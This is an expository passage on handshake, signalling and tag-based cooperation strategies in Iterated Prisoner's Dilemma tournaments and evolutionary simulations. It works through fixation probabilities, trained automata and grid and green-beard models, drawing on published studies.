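A handshake program entered alone has almost no partners to recognise. The largest test of single entries is in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), by Glynatsi, Knight and Harper. They ran 45,600 tournaments using 195 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library, including Handshake and the Collective Strategy. Each trial drew between 3 and 195 different strategies at random and played them under four sets of rules: fixed length, fixed length with noise, a random ending, and a random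 ending with noise. No strategy played a copy of itself.

For each of four sets of rules, Glynatsi and colleagues list the 15 strategies with the best median rank, on a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last. They counted tournaments with noise only if the noise level was at most 1 in 10, and those with random endings only if the chance of ending after each round was at most 1 in 10. Neither Handshake nor the Collective Strategy appears in any of the lists, so the tables do not give their exact ranks. In the fixed-length tournaments without noise, winners tended to cooperate about as often as the average player, which a program that defects against nearly everyone cannot do.

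DBS, by contrast, tops the noisy list with a median rank of 0, so it won at least half of its noisy tournaments. In 2005, only programs backed by teams had finished above it.

The Collective Strategy did better in the earlier study by Glynatsi and Knight, which also included tournaments with much heavier noise. It came 14th across 5,661 fixed-length tournaments with a noise level below one half, with a median rank of 0.087, or about ninth place in a field of 100. It also came 14th, with a median rank of 0.077, across 568 tournaments that combined noise below one half with a low chance of ending after each round.

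The Collective Strategy's signal probably had little to do with its place on these lists. It plays like ALLD against any player that fails its test, and ALLD came 15th in the first group and first in the second. At a noise level of 0.3, two players with the same two-move signal would recognise each other only 24 per cent of the time. When Glynatsi and colleagues capped the noise at 0.1, where the signal usually gets through, the Collective Strategy dropped off both lists. Handshake is the only other program in the collection designed to open with the same signal, and a random draw often leaves it out.

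## Simulated evolution: designed and machine-trained handshakes

In a reproducing population, unlike in a tournament of single entries, a successful program produces copies that can recognise one another. A handshake is therefore hardest to establish at the start, when a newcomer has no copies to recognise. Simulations can measure how often a handshake strategy survives this stage, and how well it resists invaders when it already fills the population.

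### Fixation among fourteen players

Most of these simulations use the Moran process, in which high scorers are likelier to reproduce and each new copy replaces a random player. Take 14 players, of whom i are newcomers and the rest residents, and let each play a match against each of the other 13. The number of newcomers rises when a newcomer reproduces and a resident disappears, and falls in the opposite case. If each newcomer has f_i points and each resident has g_i, a fall is γ_i = g_i/f_i times as likely as a rise. For a single newcomer, the fixation probability depends only on these ratios:

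1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ₁₃)

If newcomers and residents always score the same, every ratio in the formula is 1, and a single newcomer takes over with probability 1/14, or 0.071. The thirteen residents keep it out with probability 13/14, or 0.929. A strategy is a good invader if its probability of taking over is above 0.071, and a good resistor if its probability of keeping a newcomer out is above 0.929.

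Suppose one Collective Strategy player joins 13 ALLD players for matches of 200 rounds. It scores 199 points against each of them, 2,587 in all, while each defector scores 2,604. The ratio of a defector's score to a Collective Strategy player's is therefore slightly above 1. With two Collective Strategy players, each scores 2,986 and each defector 2,608, so the ratio drops to 0.87, and it keeps falling as the number of Collective Strategy players grows. The formula gives a fixation probability of 21.5 per cent, three times the neutral value.

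The table below shows the same calculation for four familiar strategies. Each cell is the percentage chance that a lone newcomer (left) takes over 13 residents (top).

| Newcomer | Collective Strategy | TFT | ALLD | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | – | 0.5 | 21.5 | 48 |
| TFT | 0.5 | – | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| ALLD | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 46 |
| ALLC | 0 | 7.1 | 0 | – |

As residents, TFT and the Collective Strategy keep out ALLD equally well, but they treat ALLC differently. A single ALLC player among 13 TFT players cooperates with them and scores the same, so it replaces them by luck in one run out of 14. The Collective Strategy exploits ALLC, which then has practically no chance of taking over. The handshake therefore adds protection against cooperators, which is useful because ALLC players that drift into a TFT population make it easier for ALLD to invade.

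As newcomers, both do well among defectors, but a Collective Strategy player that arrives among TFT players almost always disappears.

### The invasion barrier

Li and Kendall introduced the Collective Strategy and compared it with other strategies by a different measure, the invasion barrier, which Li defines as the smallest cluster of one strategy that can invade a population of another. For large populations, the barrier is the threshold share calculated in the theory sections. For the Collective Strategy, this share is tiny among ALLD players and about half among TFT players.

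Collective Strategy is hard to invade when it is the resident. Over 200 rounds, TFT needs 50.2 per cent of the population to outscore it, ALLD needs 99.75 per cent, and ALLC cannot outscore it at any share. Li and Kendall also find that collective behaviour helps cooperation evolve in some environments.

A barrier reflects only selection, and a small population can cross one by luck. Among 14 players, the Collective Strategy outscores TFT once it has seven copies, but with six it trails by 4,638 points to 5,406. A single copy has to spread to seven against selection, so its chance of taking over the population is only 0.5 per cent. Among three players, it needs only two copies to get ahead, and its chance is 26 per cent, much closer to the 33 per cent expected without selection.

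### Every pair among 164 strategies

Knight and colleagues ran the Moran process on a larger scale than anyone had before. They matched every pair of 164 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library, 13,366 pairs in all, in populations of 2 to 14 players. They ran each pair 1,000 times from each of three starts: a single newcomer, an even split and a single remaining resident. Matches lasted 200 rounds, and there was no mutation.

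They also checked some of the simulations against the formula. It predicted the results well for two programs that never choose at random. It failed for two that do, because their scores vary from match to match and four average scores don't capture that variation.

Three of the 164 strategies were finite automata trained for this purpose. The training algorithm alters and recombines candidate machines and keeps those that do best on a chosen measure, in this case the average fixation probability against 150 opponents when the candidate starts as half of the population. The algorithm ran for fewer than 50 generations and was not set up to look for signals.

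| Machine | States | Players in training | Noise in training | Opening against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF1 | 16 | 12 | none | C, C, D |
| TF2 | 16 | 10 | none | C, D, D |
| TF3 | 8 | 8 | 1 per cent | no signal |

TF1 cooperates after its signal, but defects in response if its partner later defects. Knight and colleagues call it functionally very similar to the Collective Strategy, which a person designed nine years earlier. Prober 4 was the only other program in the collection to reach steady cooperation with it, which took about 20 rounds. TF2 also recognises two older automata with similar openings. It defects against most others, though a few forgiving programs sometimes restore cooperation after a failed signal. Two TF1 players lose 2 points each by signalling, as do two Collective Strategy players. Two TF2 players lose 4 each.

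TF3 starts by cooperating, tolerates a few defections and then defects for the rest of the match. It will cooperate with any program that does the same.

Noise is a plausible explanation for TF3's missing signal, since it disrupts strict recognition. At an error rate of 1 in 100, two Collective Strategy players would identify each other 96 per cent of the time, but one of them would then defect by accident after about 50 rounds on average, and they would never cooperate again. But TF3 also differs from the other two machines in its number of states and the size of its training population. With only one machine of each type, the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

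### Strong residents and weak newcomers

The table gives the results for populations of 14, averaged over all opponents. The ranks are out of 164.

| Strategy | Signal | Chance of keeping out a lone newcomer | Rank as resident | Rank as newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | C, D | 0.9984 | 1 | 23 |
| TF1 | C, C, D | 0.9973 | 2 | 46 |
| TF2 | C, D, D | 0.9949 | 3 | 30 |
| Handshake | C, D | 0.9812 | 6 | 49 |
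| TF3 | none | 0.9589 | 13 | 16 |

The Collective Strategy was the best resident at every population size. A lone newcomer replaced it in fewer than 2 runs in 1,000, compared with 41 in 1,000 for GRIM. GRIM's median and lowest results were both 0.921, which matches the neutral value within sampling error, so at least half of the other strategies did about as well against GRIM as chance alone would predict. These must mostly be programs that never defect first, which GRIM, like TFT, cannot distinguish from itself.

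The best invader was a 16-state machine with no handshake, trained for tournament scores. It took over in 21 per cent of runs on average, but its median across opponents was 7.9 per cent, close to neutral. Its high average therefore comes from a minority of opponents that it beats easily, while it ties with most of the others. The invaders ranked just below it were also mostly trained for tournament scores.

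The Collective Strategy was the best invader in populations of two or three players, second with four and 11th with seven. Other aggressive strategies fell much further. ALLD, which always defects, was second with two players and 101st with 14. In a population of two, the players meet only each other, so the winner of the match is more likely to reproduce, which favours both handshakes and unconditional defection. In larger populations, a lone ALLD player scores far below reciprocators, who mostly meet one another.

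A lone handshake player has the same problem, because all 13 of its matches are against outsiders. Once there are 13 copies, each plays 12 of its 13 matches against other copies, and a newcomer with a different strategy meets only handshake players. The handshake rule therefore hurts a strategy when it is rare and protects it when it is in the majority.

From an even split, signalling also paid. With seven copies each, TF2 came first, the Collective Strategy second and TF1 third.

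Knight and colleagues doubt that one strategy can be best at both invading and resisting invasion. A stricter signal would improve TF3's resistance, but it would have to contain a D, and the best invaders in larger populations never defect first. A strategy that could detect how common its own kind was could avoid this conflict by cooperating with everybody while rare and adopting a handshake once it passed some critical number.

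### Why training for tournament scores produced no handshake

The invaders came from a project that used the same library and similar algorithms for a different goal. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues trained lookup tables, neural networks, automata and other kinds of program to get the highest average score against the strategies in the library. They usually ran the algorithm for 500 generations with 40 candidates in each, carrying the best ten over to the next.

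They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies, with matches of 200 rounds, and repeated it 50,000 times. The 11 strategies with the highest median scores had all been trained to score highly. None of them opened with a signal, and the best of them never defected first.

The programs with handshakes won many of their matches. The Collective Strategy won about 160 of its 175, Handshake about 150, TF2 138 and TF1 136. TFT won none, because it can never outscore its opponent in a match. But a narrow win over a reciprocator such as TFT earns few points, and none of the four handshake programs was among the 15 highest scorers. The highest-scoring program, a lookup table, won only 48 matches and averaged 2.96 points a round.

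Such a match counts very differently under the two training goals. Under the tournament goal, a candidate that behaves like the Collective Strategy loses 394 points by signalling when it meets TFT. Under the fixation goal, it starts with, for example, six copies among 12 players, and its score matters only relative to TFT's. With six of each, every candidate has 4,226 points and every TFT player 4,206, so the candidates are slightly ahead even though both scores are low.

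The fixation goal heavily rewards exploiting ALLC. Six Collective Strategy players would have 8,978 points each to ALLC's 3,018, while six TFT players would only tie with ALLC. The tournament goal also rewards exploiting ALLC, but the library has few programs that can be exploited this way and many that retaliate. Knight and colleagues also conclude that the training goal caused the handshakes, and they suggest that the harsh retaliators in the collection are a likely reason why score-trained programs avoid defecting first.

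Recognition itself still helps a program trained for score. The winning lookup table chooses its move based on the opponent's first two moves and the last two moves of both players. Harper and colleagues found that tables with access to the opening rounds generally did better than tables without it. These programs classify opponents by their opening moves, without defecting themselves.

Training for fixation does not always produce a handshake. When Knight and colleagues restricted it to strategies that remember only one round, it typically produced GRIM. They also tried to evolve something like the Collective Strategy, and one result was a lookup table that opens with D, C, then plays TFT with opponents that open the same way and defects against all others.

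### What contests between two strategies leave out

Each of these simulations contains only two strategies, and neither can mutate. Indirect invasion needs three, because a neutral mutant must first make the resident strategy's population vulnerable to an exploiter. But the results do contain both steps of such an invasion.

The Collective Strategy's worst result as a resident was 0.921, the neutral value. The opponent must have been Handshake, the only other program with which the Collective Strategy cooperates. Handshake's own worst result was 0.514, so some program in the library took over a population of Handshake players in 49 per cent of runs. The formula gives 46 per cent for a purpose-built mimic, so this program must behave much like one. If Handshake arrived first and this program second, a Collective Strategy population would therefore fall to one and then the other in about 4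 per cent of cases, compared with the average of 0.16 per cent that Knight and colleagues measured for a single newcomer.

TF2 is a milder example of an accidental mimic. It shares Handshake's first two moves, so Handshake accepts it, but TF2's handshake requires a D in round 3, where Handshake plays C. The transitions listed in the paper's appendix imply that TF2 then settles into a cycle, defecting in two rounds out of three, while Handshake cooperates to the end. TF2 wins the match by 862 to 202, and a single TF2 would take over a group of 13 Handshake players about 37 per cent of the time. Against the Collective Strategy, which stops cooperating after round 3, TF2 only ties, at 205 each.

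Nobody in these experiments wrote a program to exploit the trained machines, and the training did not include opponents that could adapt to them. TF1's 0.997 and TF2's 0.995 are therefore results against programs that were not designed to recognise their signals.

In *Collective behavior and kin selection in evolutionary IPD* (2010), Li and Kendall study a defence against imitators in which a player uses the Collective Strategy with some probability and ALLD otherwise. They report that a population of such players expels false members, which prevents indirect invasion, and holds together well in simulations.

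Two handshakes from two successful training runs are also a small sample. They show that an algorithm can find a handshake without help, but not how often it would. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings depend on which strategies the library contains. They did not test the effect of noise, which they expect to make handshakes brittle.

### A player that works out who is who

The idea of a player that behaves differently when rare predates Knight and colleagues' work. In *The Art of War*, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2014) describe an "information player" that recognises its own kind without any fixed sequence of moves and estimates how many of its kind there are.

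In its first ten rounds against a new opponent, the information player chooses moves only to learn about that opponent. It assumes that the opponent's next move depends on the result of the previous round, which can be CC, CD, DC or DD. It counts how often it has seen each result and picks the move most likely to lead to the result it has seen least. It breaks ties by running the match history through a fixed scrambling function.

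All of this depends only on moves that both players have seen, so two information players can predict each other exactly. An opponent that makes an unpredicted move is therefore an outsider, and without noise an outsider usually makes one within three moves. With noise, the information player weighs each unpredicted move against the chance that it was an error. At an error rate of 5 per cent, an information player that accepted a 10 per cent risk of misjudging one of its own could identify 98 per cent of the players of the most confusing strategy in ten rounds.

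This is still a handshake, but the password changes with the opponent's replies, so watching one match would not reveal it. A mimic would have to carry out the same calculation.

After round ten, the information player always cooperates with its own kind. Against outsiders, it uses its estimates to choose the strategy that would most improve its group's score relative to theirs, which depends on how common its group is. It usually cooperates with cooperative residents while its group is rare, then defects against them once its group is in the majority. It also keeps updating its estimate of whether each opponent is a member, so a recognised member that started defecting would lose its status, as it does with the Collective Strategy.

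Lee and colleagues introduced a single information player into populations of other strategies, with occasional errors in play and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. It took over TFT populations 44 times as often as a neutral mutant would, ALLC populations 58 times as often, ALLD populations 5.5 times and Pavlov populations about twice. It also spread among the zero-determinant strategies they tried, at 16 times the neutral rate for a generous version and 51 times for an extortionate one. None of these strategies invaded populations of information players.

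The errors partly explain the sharp contrast with the Collective Strategy among TFT players. They make TFT players retaliate against one another for long stretches, so a newcomer that keeps cooperating does well. In the same simulations, even ALLC took over TFT populations 49 times as often as a neutral mutant. The information player has ALLC's advantage while it is rare but, unlike ALLC, does not become easy for defectors to exploit.

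The information player has demanding requirements. Each player needs a permanent identity number so that the information player can remember every individual between matches, and it must learn whenever a player dies and a new one arrives. It also assumes that all outsiders play the same strategy. Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015), in the published version, describe the result as a cooperative coalition that eventually turns to unilateral defection against everyone else. When this kind of recognition succeeds, the group cooperates internally and eliminates outsiders, including those who had been cooperating with it.

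Lee and colleagues suggest that an opponent might beat the information player by imitating it, but they did not test the player against programs designed to model or deceive it. Their rule is public, so anyone could program a player to follow it for ten rounds.

### Leaders and helpers on a grid

In all these models, each player meets everyone else. Li and colleagues placed their players on a grid of 200 by 200 squares, where each plays only with its eight neighbours. The strategy with the highest score in each neighbourhood then takes over the central square. A newcomer with a few copies next to it can meet mostly members of its own group, even if the group is rare in the whole population.

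The strategy opens with C, D, C, C, D and defects against any opponent that doesn't play the same sequence. Each member starts as a leader, and in every generation a leader becomes a helper with probability 0.7. Helpers never change back. Two leaders cooperate with each other. When a leader meets a helper, the leader defects from round 7 onwards and the helper cooperates. Two helpers alternate between joint defection and joint cooperation.

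The group started with 20 per cent of the grid, scattered at random, against one other strategy at a time. It displaced all six opponents that Li and colleagues show, including TFT, GRIM, ALLC and ALLD, within 200 generations. ALLC and ALLD lasted three to five generations. Against TFT, the group first shrank sharply, then formed clusters, which grew until no TFT players were left. When the group started with half the grid, it eliminated TFT in 13 generations.

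Li and colleagues calculate that a group needs a cluster of at least nine, a full three-by-three square, to survive among TFT players. When members are placed at random on 20 per cent of the grid, such a square is unlikely to appear, because each of the roughly 40,000 possible squares is full with a probability of 0.2⁹, about one in two million. The first clusters must therefore have grown out of smaller groups, presumably while scattered members were still lowering the scores of the TFT players around them.

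The helpers allow a cluster to grow. In matches of 50 rounds, a leader on the straight edge of a cluster has five cluster members and three TFT players as neighbours. It scores 146 points against another leader, 231 against a helper and 56 against a TFT player. A TFT player surrounded by its own kind scores 8 × 150, or 1,200.

| Helpers among the five members | Leader's total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 898 |
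| 3 | 1,153 |
| 4 | 1,238 |
| 5 | 1,323 |

With four or five helpers, the leader outscores every TFT player in reach, and the cluster takes over the neighbouring squares. With three, it holds its position. Li and colleagues conclude that at least 60 per cent of the group must be helpers. If 70 per cent are helpers, a leader on the edge has at least four next to it about 53 per cent of the time.

Leaders don't need helpers against ALLD, because neighbouring members on the grid are always partners. Two neighbouring leaders surrounded by defectors get 489 points each, while no defector gets more than 408.

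The group's success against TFT depends on the rule that each square copies the top scorer in its neighbourhood, which lets the group win even though most of its members do badly. If 70 per cent are helpers, a leader averages about 205 points in a match within the group and a helper about 75. The group's average is 114, well below the 150 that TFT players get from one another, because a leader and the helper it exploits earn 5 points a round between them, while two cooperators earn 6.

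If players instead met at random and reproduced in proportion to their scores, the group would need about 60 per cent of the population to outscore TFT, even if something kept the share of helpers at 70 per cent. A group using the same handshake without helpers would need about 50 per cent. Either group would shrink if it started at 20 per cent.

It also depends on leaders constantly turning into new helpers, since the old ones die out here too. Li and colleagues fix the conversion rate at 0.7 and do not let it evolve. A member that gave the signal but never became a helper would always have the higher-scoring role, as would all its copies. Such a member should spread because, as Hingston (2010) explains in *Evolving Group Strategies for IPD*, selection acts on individuals and not on the group they belong to. Once its copies had replaced the others, the leaders on the edge would again score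 898 points, and the group could no longer displace TFT.

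## Simulations in which the tag is visible before play

The players in the previous section had to use moves to find out who they were facing. A visible tag makes this unnecessary and also lets players choose whom to play. But it does not stop mimics, which only have to display the same tag.

### Tags that guide the choice of partner

The computer scientist John Holland introduced tags of this kind in *Hidden Order* (1995). He proposed that arbitrary, evolving marks could lead agents to interact selectively and so form groups with boundaries. In 1997 Rick Riolo applied the idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in simulations where agents used tags to choose their partners. In Robson's model, by contrast, players meet at random and the signal changes only how they treat each other.

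The 200-round scores from the theory sections show how much partner choice can achieve. If a few TFT newcomers among ALLD residents play a share a of their matches against one another, they average 199 + 401a. The residents average 200, so the newcomers outscore them even if only one match in 400 is with a fellow newcomer. Among TFT residents, who get 600 from one another, Handshake players score less even if they meet only members, because they then get 598. A tagged group that defects against outsiders could at best tie with the TFT residents at 600, and only if it never met an outsider.

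Partner choice therefore lets cooperators find one another among defectors, but it gives a closed group no advantage over established reciprocators. It does not protect the group either, because a mimic with the right tag also gets cooperators as partners.

### Helping agents with similar tags

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, dropped repetition altogether. Their population has 100 agents. Each has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance, which is zero or more. A generation has three steps:

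1. Each agent meets three others, chosen at random, and can help each of them. It helps if the difference between the two tags is no larger than its own tolerance. Helping lowers the helper's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1.
2. The program compares each agent with another chosen at random, and the one with the higher score gets an offspring.
3. The offspring inherits its parent's tag and tolerance. With a chance of 1 in 10 it gets a new random tag instead, and with the same chance its tolerance shifts by a small random amount, typically about 0.01.

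Agents remember nothing and know nothing about how others have behaved, and a pair is unlikely to meet twice. Each meeting is therefore like one player's move in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, with refusing to help equivalent to D. Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped in 73.6 per cent of their meetings.

At the start, tags and tolerances are random and agents help about two thirds of the time. Agents with low tolerance receive help from tolerant ones and give little back, so they spread. In a typical run, the average tolerance fell to 0.02 by generation 70 and the helping rate to 43 per cent. By then there were a few small groups whose members happened to have nearly identical tags. One of these groups grew until it held 75 to 80 per cent of the population, and its members helped one another.

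A dominant cluster lasts until its members become too tolerant. Selection against tolerance is weak inside the cluster, and because tolerance cannot fall below zero, mutations in members with tolerance near zero push the average up. Eventually a mutant appears whose tag is close enough for most of the cluster to help it, but whose own tolerance is too low for it to help them. Its offspring inherit its tag, help one another and replace the old cluster. The helping rate drops sharply during each replacement and then recovers. On average, a cluster's tolerance is 0.010 when it becomes dominant and 0.027 at its end.

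Traulsen and Schuster (2003) solved a simplified version in *A minimal model for tag-based cooperation* and traced these swings to random changes that make intolerant agents tolerant more often than the reverse. The Collective Strategy loses its protection in a similar way when it drifts to Handshake, because in both cases members stop discriminating while nobody is exploiting them.

The helping rate depends heavily on the number of meetings and the cost of helping. It was 4.3 per cent with two meetings per agent in each generation, 73.6 per cent with three and 79.2 per cent with ten. It stayed between 73.5 and 73.7 per cent as the cost of helping rose from 0.05 to 0.3, then fell to 60.1 per cent at a cost of 0.4, 24.7 per cent at 0.5 and 2.2 per cent at 0.6.

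The reproduction rule explains why the rate hardly changes at low cost. An agent gives help at most three times, so if the cost is below one third, its total cost is less than the benefit of receiving help once. Helping then affects the ranking of two agents only when both have received help equally often. Because reproduction depends only on the ranking, every cost below one third has the same effect. When Riolo and colleagues instead made the chance of copying another agent depend on how much better it had done, the helping rate with a single meeting per generation was 49 per cent, compared with 2 per cent under the original rule.

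### What happens when agents may refuse their own kind

Since tolerance cannot be negative, an agent in this model always helps another with exactly the same tag. Ten generations after a cluster becomes dominant, 97 per cent of its members share the same tag, so they help one another whatever their tolerance.

Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, repeated the simulation but let tolerance fall very slightly below zero. An agent with negative tolerance helped nobody. In 30 runs of 30,000 generations, the helping rate was 1.48 per cent instead of 73.6 per cent.

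An agent that refuses everyone has only a small advantage over the others in its cluster. It receives as much help as they do, about three times per generation, and saves the 0.3 points that they spend on helping. It therefore wins the comparisons in which both agents have received equal help, and about 58 per cent of comparisons overall, so it has roughly a sixth more offspring than a helper. Roberts and Sherratt conclude that similarity worked in the original model only because agents with the same tag had to help each other. Once agents could share a tag without helping, each cluster faced an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

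Riolo and colleagues replied that they had reproduced this result but that it depended on how often mutation created agents that never help. A rough calculation supports this. If a cluster's tolerance is around 0.01 and a typical mutation changes it by 0.01, about 16 per cent of mutations make it negative, which produces an agent that never helps. One offspring in ten has a mutated tolerance, so a population of 100 gets one or two of these agents per generation.

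In a more general version, they found that cooperation could emerge if such mutations were less common. It could also emerge if refusal was a separate trait that an agent either had or lacked. They gave no helping rates for these versions and said that the outcome depended on many factors, including the number of meetings and the cost of helping. They agreed that refusers can invade any single cluster, but argued that the overall helping rate depends on how quickly new clusters of cooperators replace those that collapse. They suggested that a tag that is hard to copy, such as an accent, might slow the collapse.

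Given this exchange, the 73.6 per cent result applies to agents that must help exact copies of themselves. Axelrod, who developed the original model with two colleagues, later accepted much of the objection. In 2006 he and Ross Hammond wrote that tags may not sustain widespread cooperation unless a bias towards similar others has already evolved.

### Species that can see each other's labels

Hingston's agents play the repeated game and can see their opponent's species. They cannot change species, so no outsider can copy the label, and defection inside a group can be studied separately from imitation.

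In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma for Species*, Hingston (2009) gave each species a fixed strategy and allowed no mutation. One species, Clique, always cooperates with its own members and always defects against others. Matches lasted 50 rounds on average. Clique eliminated ALLC in about five generations. Against TFT, with 50 players of each species at the start, Clique was the only survivor in 58 of 100 runs and TFT in the other 42. Clique and TFT score equally when Clique makes up 48.7 per cent of the population, close to the 49.7 per cent calculated earlier for a tagged group over 200 rounds.

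Hingston also tested a team with leaders and helpers as separate species. Five leaders and 45 helpers faced 50 TFT players. The helpers died out after about ten generations, as the earlier argument predicts, but by then they had cut TFT's share to around 35 per cent on average. The remaining players all cooperated, so the leaders kept the share they had gained until chance decided which species survived. TFT went extinct within 100 generations in 45 runs, and the leaders in 14. The same team did worse against Clique, which defects on the helpers and so loses less to them. The leaders survived in 38 runs and Clique in 62.

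Clique's members could not turn against one another in these runs, but in the 2010 paper Hingston let strategies mutate. At first, agents had no memory. Each had one fixed move for its own species and one for the other, which makes four possible strategies. If everyone in a species plays Clique, a mutant that defects against its own species gets 5 instead of 3 from each fellow member, who gets 0 instead of 3. The species as a whole does worse, but the mutant has more offspring than the others, so defection spreads.

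A change from defecting to cooperating with one's own species cannot spread either. When everyone else defects, a lone cooperator gets 0 instead of 1 from each member of its species, while each of those members gets 5 instead of 1. The cooperator therefore has fewer offspring, even though its partners gain four times what it loses.

Hingston simulated two such species, each starting with 50 agents with random strategies and a 5 per cent chance of mutation for each move. Over 20 runs of 1,000 generations, agents cooperated with their own species about 5.5 per cent of the time and with the other species about 5.6 per cent. Almost all of this cooperation came from mutation, since selection kept removing the cooperators. When Hingston lowered one species' mutation rate to 1 per cent, its members cooperated with each other 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent in the species that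 still mutated at 5 per cent. The species with the higher mutation rate also shrank to an average of 38 agents out of 100.

The outcome changed when agents could also react to the previous round. Each agent had an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible results of a round, with one set for its own species and another for the other species, which gives 1,024 possible strategies. By generation 40, the species that would survive made up about 90 per cent of the population. Its members cooperated with one another about 80 per cent of the time and with the other species about 70 per cent. In almost every run, one species died out before generation 200.

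Reciprocity accounts for most of this rise from 5 to 80 per cent. In a single species with the same one-round memory, where the label has no function, cooperation took over within 15 to 35 generations. Two species that could not tell each other apart also came to cooperate, and in five of ten runs both survived for 1,000 generations. The label mainly made competition between the species fiercer. Members of a visible group still need to respond to defection after recognising their partner, as the Collective Strategy does.

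In a student paper by de Jong, *Effects of Group-based Agents on Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, agents with longer memories also came to favour their own groups. These agents move around a grid, recognise relatives or fellow clan members, and base their moves on three past rounds. The winning strategies cooperated inside the group and defected outside it. But subgroups with similar strategies formed within the larger groups and limited cooperation across them, more so as groups grew. The model keeps one history for each type of relation, not for each opponent, so an agent may punish one clan member for what another did, which deters defectors inside a group poorly.

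### In-group favouritism on a grid

Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, studied what tags add when agents interact mostly with their neighbours and their offspring settle next to them. Their grid has 50 by 50 sites, each with four neighbours. An agent's tag is one of four colours, and two further traits determine whether it helps neighbours of its own colour and whether it helps those of other colours. All three traits mutate independently, so an agent can have a colour that others help while helping nobody itself.

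An agent begins each period with a 12 per cent chance of reproducing. Each time it helps a neighbour, its own chance falls by one percentage point and the neighbour's rises by three. Offspring can only be placed in an empty site next to the parent. Each agent then has a 10 per cent chance of dying, and one immigrant with random traits arrives per period. To separate the effects of location and colour, Hammond and Axelrod also ran versions with random meetings and versions without tags. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which agents helped, averaged over the last 100 of 2,000 periods.

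| Version | Helping costs a third of the benefit | Helping costs two thirds of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Random meetings, no tags | 4.6 | – |
| Random meetings, tags | 14.5 | – |
| Neighbours, no tags | 75.3 | 14.0 |
| Neighbours, tags | 74.2 | 56.1 |

With random meetings, tags raised the helping rate only to 14.5 per cent, because selfish agents evolved the same colours as the helpful ones. On the grid, when helping required only a small sacrifice, tags did not change the helping rate but did change who helped whom. About 76 per cent of agents helped only their own colour, 13 per cent helped everyone and 9 per cent helped nobody. Tags raised the share of agents willing to help somebody from 74 to 89 per cent, but most of them refused to help neighbours of other colours.

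Tags became important when the cost of helping was high relative to the benefit. At least half of the population was willing to help only when the cost was at most 47 per cent of the benefit without tags, and at most 78 per cent with them.

The advantage arises at borders between colours. When an empty site lies between a region where agents help only their own colour and a region of selfish agents of another colour, the helpful side is more likely to fill it. An agent on the helpful side with two neighbours of its own colour exchanges help with both, which raises its chance of reproducing from 12 to 16 per cent. The selfish agent across the gap gets no help and stays at 12 per cent. An agent that helped everyone would also support the selfish agents it touched.

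Selfish agents that share their helpful neighbours' colour are more dangerous than those of another colour, because the neighbours cannot tell them from other helpers. Their offspring settle beside them, so as a selfish patch grows, its members have fewer helpers to exploit. Nothing limits exploitation this way in a mixed population.

Hammond and Axelrod found that the result held under several changes. The helping rate was 78.1 per cent with two colours instead of four, and 77.1 per cent when the grid started full of selfish agents. When agents misjudged one time in ten whether a neighbour shared their colour, the rate was 69.1 per cent. When only half of the meetings were between neighbours, the rate was 57.5 per cent with tags and 44.4 per cent without.

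*The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026) objects that earlier models of cooperation between similar individuals assume exact recognition, whereas animals often identify kin by several imperfect cues. On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, however, a 10 per cent error rate in reading colour lowered helping by only five percentage points. Noise at that level does far more damage to the two-move handshake. It makes a third of recognitions fail, and a misread opening makes a Handshake player defect for the rest of the match, while a misread colour affects only one decision.

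*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* generalises Hammond and Axelrod's model and reports that cooperation is higher when the groups are removed. This fits the left-hand column of the table, where neighbours without tags do slightly better than neighbours with them, and it weakens the case that favouring one's own group sustains cooperation there. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (2025) finds that tagged agents cooperate more when the empty sites on the grid are broken up unevenly. Neither of these newer models overturns the finding that tags need some other support.

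### Many tags that keep changing

Biologists call a gene a green beard if it gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with that mark. In *Altruism through beard chromodynamics* (2006), Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen found that when one gene controlled both the mark and the help, the dynamics were highly unstable and altruism disappeared, even though tag and behaviour never separated. When separate, loosely linked genes controlled them, many "beard colours" existed side by side and altruism persisted, even in a population with only weak spatial structure.

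Loose linkage lets selfish agents acquire any colour, but it also lets altruists acquire a new one. Selfish agents benefit only from altruists of their own colour, so they do best with a common colour. Altruists with a rare colour meet few agents that exploit them, and they increase until selfish agents with that colour appear and spread. As long as several colours are present, losing one does not end cooperation. Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, compare this to fashion, where early adopters of a trend switch to another once many people have copied it.

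This is the succession of signals that Wiseman and Yilankaya describe, but with many signals present at once. Weak spatial structure matters because it gives altruists of a rare colour neighbours of their own kind to help.

The models differ in their assumptions about both genes and space, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Aubier and Lerch criticise earlier work on green beards for this, and built a population-genetic model to separate the two effects. They frame the questions as how often similar individuals meet for reasons other than the tag, and whether the same gene affects the tag and the behaviour.

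### Tags that withhold cooperation

Cooperation needs no tag if similar individuals meet often enough. In *Evil green beards*, García, van Veelen and Traulsen (2014) studied what happens when tags are available, varying assortment, the extent to which individuals meet others of their own type. At low assortment, they found the familiar cycle between tag-based cooperation and defection. At high assortment, they found a different cycle, in which individuals used tags to deny help to those without them. Cooperation with everyone did not become established, although high assortment would favour it without tags.

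In a small example, helping gives the recipient 3 points and lowers the helper's score by 1. A player meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population.

Suppose first that r is 0.1. A few players who help everyone in a population of defectors average 3 × 0.1 − 1, or −0.7, and die out. Players who help only those with their own tag average 0.2, so they spread. Once they have taken over, each gets 2. A defector that copies the tag then averages 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, so cooperation collapses, as in Robson's one-shot game.

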